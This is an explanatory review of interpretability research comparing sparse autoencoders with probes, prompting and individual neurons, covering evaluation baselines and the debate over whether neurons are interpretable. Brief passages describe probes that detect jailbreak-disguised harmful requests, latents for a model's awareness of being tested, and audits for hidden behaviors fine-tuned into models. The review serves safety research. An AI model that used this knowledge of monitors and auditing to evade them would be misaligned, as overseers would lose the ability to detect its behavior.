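Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from poor labels. Choosing the latent by examples instead of by its label raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, without looking inside the model, reached 0.914, so the detection test was not very demanding. Better selection did not help with steering, where the SAE was far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The linear probe was even worse at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for producing it.

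In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the steering comparison also suffered from bad labels. They matched latents to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA results in *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is unequal, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new topics. Those topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. But SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, which is good evidence that the selected latents affect what the model writes in the way their labels suggest. It does not show that an SAE has a usable latent for any concept a user might choose.

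### Harmful requests and a change of priorities at DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test closer to everyday safety work, in which they trained probes to recognize when a user wants help with something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only for a word count. The final test used different datasets and disguises from those in training.

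Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

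The comparison slightly favored ordinary probes. The team had used SAEs to find accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and had removed those differences before the test. The ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on them.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but together with negative results from other teams, it led them to give basic SAE research a lower priority and study other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behavior. DeepMind still released a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

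### Transformers with random weights

The comparisons with probes and prompts test whether SAEs are useful, while null baselines test whether a high score is evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so their SAEs should score much worse if the scores reflect learned concepts.

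In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores for automated interpretability and reconstruction. Their interpretability scores overlapped for the largest model, although the smallest random models scored lower. In a control that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared, interpretability fell almost to chance.

SAEs may score well on random transformers because these models still receive the same input whenever a word appears, so an SAE can find latents that respond to single words, which are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the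 later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The usual scores did not detect this difference between the latents found in trained and random models.

### SAEs with frozen components

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but kept part of the SAE random. They tested three variants:

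- The frozen decoder had random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learned when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder had random weights for deciding which activations triggered each latent. The thresholds and the decoder could still learn.

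According to the abstract, these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each pair uses the best variant for that score. The table gives more results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 0.5 in the probing tests.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
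|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single frozen variant matches the trained SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs across two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing with one latent in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The frozen variants still scored much higher than one would expect if good scores required learned features.

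For probing, the size of the SAE probably explains much of this. The test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, which acts like a large tuning budget. With so many to choose from, some random latents will correlate with the concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is at a right angle to r. Training can choose any such u, so the result can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the variant has practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but this does not rule out partial alignment. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only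 about 0.3 with a new target, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the performance did not depend on the looser limit.

The causal editing test had a more basic problem on another model, Llama 3. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Scores near 0.5 on that model are therefore weak evidence that an SAE works.

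### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each example. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

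In the simplest version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested sets of latents) recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

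Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 ICML paper, provides similar evidence from real SAEs trained from different seeds. With limited compute, their reconstructions could appear to have converged while their directions were hardly more alike than random ones.

TopK's success also shows that an SAE can recover the features, at least when the data fit the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues call this advantage an artifact of the artificial data, because frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones on real activations. That conclusion doesn't follow from their results. If the usual scores don't reveal whether an SAE has found meaningful features, those scores can't show that TopK failed to find them in a real model. TopK also came first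 on a second artificial dataset with more realistic relations between features.

When either kind of null baseline scores as well as a trained SAE, the score does not show that the SAE found real features, though it may have found some. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The evidence that SAEs miss useful information comes from other work, such as DeepMind's probes on reconstructed activations.

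TopK has weaknesses too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that were active for a sentence stayed active when someone paraphrased it. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rarely used latent would stay active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Many rare latents only just rank in the top k, so a small change in wording can drop them below the cutoff.

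### Whether SAE benchmarks can measure progress

Developers of new SAE designs usually report small improvements on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In May 2026, Chanin (2026) examined six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checking how much scores varied when only the evaluation's random seed changed, whether the tests could tell SAEs apart during training, and, where possible, whether the scores agreed with the truth on artificial data.

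Two tests of SAEs failed badly. Both switch off the latents most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on probes. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. At its standard setting, one of the tests, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones on artificial data. Chanin recommends against using either test.

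Sparse probing did better, and its scores mostly rose with the true quality of the SAE. With one latent, however, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues report a smaller gap in their abstract, 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs, although they averaged three runs. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.004.

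Even that version was poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each of the three training seeds. The tests broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the similar variants. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant trend towards better probes.

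### Finding concepts that nobody specified

The best argument for SAEs is that they don't require someone to name the concept first, as probes and steering vectors do. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't collect labeled examples of it. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so the auditor can look at which ones are active when the model behaves strangely. Benchmarks with a fixed list of concepts, such as *AxBench*, do not test this use.

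Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic researchers use SAEs to examine transcripts with worrying behavior. The researchers look for important active latents, which may indicate, for example, distress or an awareness of being tested. They can then use these latents as probes to search other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Partly for this reason, some researchers have returned to individual neurons instead.

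Der and colleagues tried to reduce the number of latents by averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before applying an SAE. In one example, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while those in the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge rated the averaged latents the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often identify exact words.

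This experiment compares one kind of SAE with another, so it doesn't show that either kind finds problems a simpler method would miss. Semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, was a good baseline in an earlier auditing exercise at Anthropic. A fair test would give auditors the same model and the same amount of time, with and without an SAE, and count the problems they find.

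## Single neurons: a baseline that had been measured in the wrong place

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. But studies of how models carry out particular tasks usually compared SAE latents with neurons measured at a layer's output, where single coordinates have no special meaning. In 2026, researchers who measured neurons one step earlier found that they could explain a model's grammar with about as few neurons as SAE latents. Researchers still dispute the broader claim that most neurons have one understandable job.

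### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process each token separately. In models such as Llama, an MLP layer computes two weighted sums of its input for every neuron i, a gate g_i and a value u_i. The neuron's activation is

h_i = SiLU(g_i) · u_i

where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z). This function is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, so a neuron has little effect unless its gate is open. Each neuron has a fixed output vector d_i, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, scaled by the activations:

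m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + ... + h_n d_n

Skip connections add m to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 MLP layers, but its residual stream has only 4,096 numbers per token.

The axes of the output m are arbitrary, because the next weights can undo any rotation. Suppose a layer's output is (1, 0) and the next layer reads it with the weights (2, 1), which gives 2 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the output into (0.71, 0.71) and the weights into (0.71, 2.12), which still gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The network computes the same function, but an output that used one coordinate now uses two. In a real transformer, everything that writes to or reads from the residual stream would have to rotate together. This is another reparameterization, and a count of how many output coordinates matter depends on which version of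 the network the researcher has.

The hidden activations are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. With ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative values to zero, two neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Later weights therefore can't simply undo the rotation.

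Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them. A neuron in a privileged basis can still respond to several unrelated things. But if any individual coordinates in an MLP layer are meaningful on their own, the hidden activations are the natural place to look for them.

### Circuits for subjects and verbs

Earlier work had used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline for SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters for finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for one of a model's behaviors.

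The main test was subject-verb agreement. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should score "have" higher than "has". The metric m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The test used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The two sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.

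To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured m(C). They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's units and leaving the rest free, which gives m(rest). With m(M) for the intact model and m(∅) for the model with all units fixed, the two measures are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

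Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the model with everything fixed scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if other parts of the model could do the same job without it.

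On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, even though the hidden layer has 3.5 times as many coordinates to choose from. Using hidden activations as the neuron baseline removed most of the apparent advantage of SAEs over neurons, although SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller.

The remaining gap came from the method of choosing units. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, a standard technique that estimates a unit's importance by averaging gradients at several points between two activation values. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP treats parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights and the σ(z) in SiLU.

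A single SiLU shows why this can help. At z = −2 its output is −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is −0.09, and multiplying it by z gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients correct the sign by averaging the gradient over points between 0 and −2. If we instead hold σ(−2) = 0.12 constant, the gradient is 0.12 and the product is −0.24, which matches the output. In a deep network neither method is exact, and integrated gradients are noisy.

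With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to SAEs on MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues also used RelP for the SAEs, which improved slightly, so the comparison was fair in this respect. Neuron circuits were also smaller than those of the alternatives when the method was given only one sentence from each pair, which is closer to real use. Tests with the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

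The comparison used existing SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the hidden activations, or a better one of any kind, could still give smaller circuits. But neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so they are preferable when the two perform equally well. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new method for learning features be compared with MLP neurons. They note that influential 2025 work on tracing circuits had tested neurons only by choosing the most active ones, without applying its own gradient method to them.

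They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic researchers had found using learned features in another model. The match is less striking because the researchers chose the 23 by hand.

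Changing the activations is a better test. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" altered its top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

A small number of neurons can still form a complicated circuit. Reaching 80% faithfulness on the grammar task took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

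### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's earlier research on InceptionV1, an image classifier, had helped establish the opposite view. One of the classifier's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

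Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Neurons were also generally readable in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

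Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of what looks unrelated in a neuron's behavior to the neuron extending its role step by step during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

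The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one thing. It also can't be compared directly with the low figures from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron have changed since then.

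The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more precise measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

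They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text. In another test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only fits past examples.

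Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership. But some of the evidence for neurons comes from outside the company, including from Arora's team and two researchers at Anthropic.

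### What a neuron adds to the output

The Anthropic researchers asked what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the model processes a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it processes one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated jobs when judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect is the same in both cases.

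To interpret a neuron's output vector, they used the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer changes, averaged over many texts (Elie, *J-space, open models*). Combined with the weights that turn the final layer into words, this gives the words that the vector tends to make more likely.

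Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different properties, so neither confirms the other. A neuron always adds the same vector or its negative, so that vector can represent a single concept even if all kinds of text activate the neuron. Whether the John neuron represents a single concept also depends on how "concept" is defined. A hacking tool and an evangelist share only a name, so an auditor who sees the neuron active still doesn't know which of them the model is representing.

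*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason for caution about reading one concept from one vector. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each made the model do one task, but their sum made it do an unrelated one. These results show that a vector's effect at one strength may not predict its effect at another. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so they don't show that ordinary neurons behave this way.

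In their second post, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using example texts, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without labeled training data. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. In *AxBench*, prompting the model had beaten every trained steering method, so matching those methods does not make neurons the best way to steer.

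The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had fine-tuned into models. This is closer to finding problems that nobody specified in advance, the use for which SAEs seemed most promising.

### A smaller share, but more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

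In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
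| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether large models look cleaner therefore depends on whether one reports the share of neurons or the number. The number matters more for explaining everything a model does on a token. Investigating a single behavior may require far fewer neurons, as the 200 for subject-verb agreement suggest.

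The fixed limit of 2.9% may exaggerate the increase. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. The limit is 0.087 at a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 at a loss of 2.0. A fixed absolute limit would probably make the larger models look somewhat better.

The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% doesn't count the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit, which is still less than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

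The router may be part of why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look clean. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will look selective even if they would respond to many other kinds. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends less on token identity.

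These measurements are about how many neurons a model needs, and they neither confirm nor refute the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The group plans to study that claim separately.

### Compression in one place and not in another

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how neurons could be fairly clean even if superposition is real. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 numbers. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

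This would fit the results of Arora and colleagues, who needed far more coordinates at the output than in the hidden layer. It would also leave a role for SAEs or similar methods in the residual stream, where individual coordinates are not a good alternative.

Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarizes their objections, which MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

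Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. His estimate does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage. A person could label most neurons and still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

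### Applying the tests used on SAEs

Researchers found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on transformers with random weights, or with some of the SAE's own parts frozen at random values, could score nearly as well as ordinary ones. Claims about neurons need similar null baselines, and a natural one is a random direction in the hidden layer, which mixes thousands of neurons. If random directions score as well as neurons, the neurons' axes have no special status.

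The result on circuits nearly includes this control. The axes of the MLP output are largely arbitrary, so the 100-fold difference in circuit size shows that the choice of axes matters. The control is inexact because the output also has fewer coordinates than the hidden layer.

Goodfire's sparsity result would probably pass too. If a researcher rotated the 4,096 activations at random, the new values would roughly follow a bell curve. The largest 7.8% by magnitude would account for only about 38% of the sum of squares. Setting the rest to zero would discard most of the signal in the chosen experts and probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%.

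The evidence about meaning is harder to judge. Tigges and colleagues appropriately include random-direction baselines in their study of neurons' computational roles, but they measure their 95% detection accuracy against random text, which is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to the word "Colorado", a vague description such as "places in the western United States" could score well because almost no random passage would contain the word. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would test the description properly. Neurons in an untrained network might also do well against random text, because SAE latents in random transformers often responded to single words that were easy to describe.

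Cammarata's 90% depends even more on judgment. The idea that neurons extend their role step by step can connect things as different as "iy" and "do it yourself", and a language model can probably find a link between many unrelated topics. A useful control would be to combine activating texts from two randomly chosen neurons and count how often the same auditor still reports one main job. If that happened often, 90% for real neurons would mean much less.

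*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises a different problem. It argues that safety researchers need explanations that hold in situations nobody anticipated, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, strings that cause models to malfunction, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests comparing any explanation of a model's behavior with a simple baseline, which is how well one can predict that behavior by reading the prompt.
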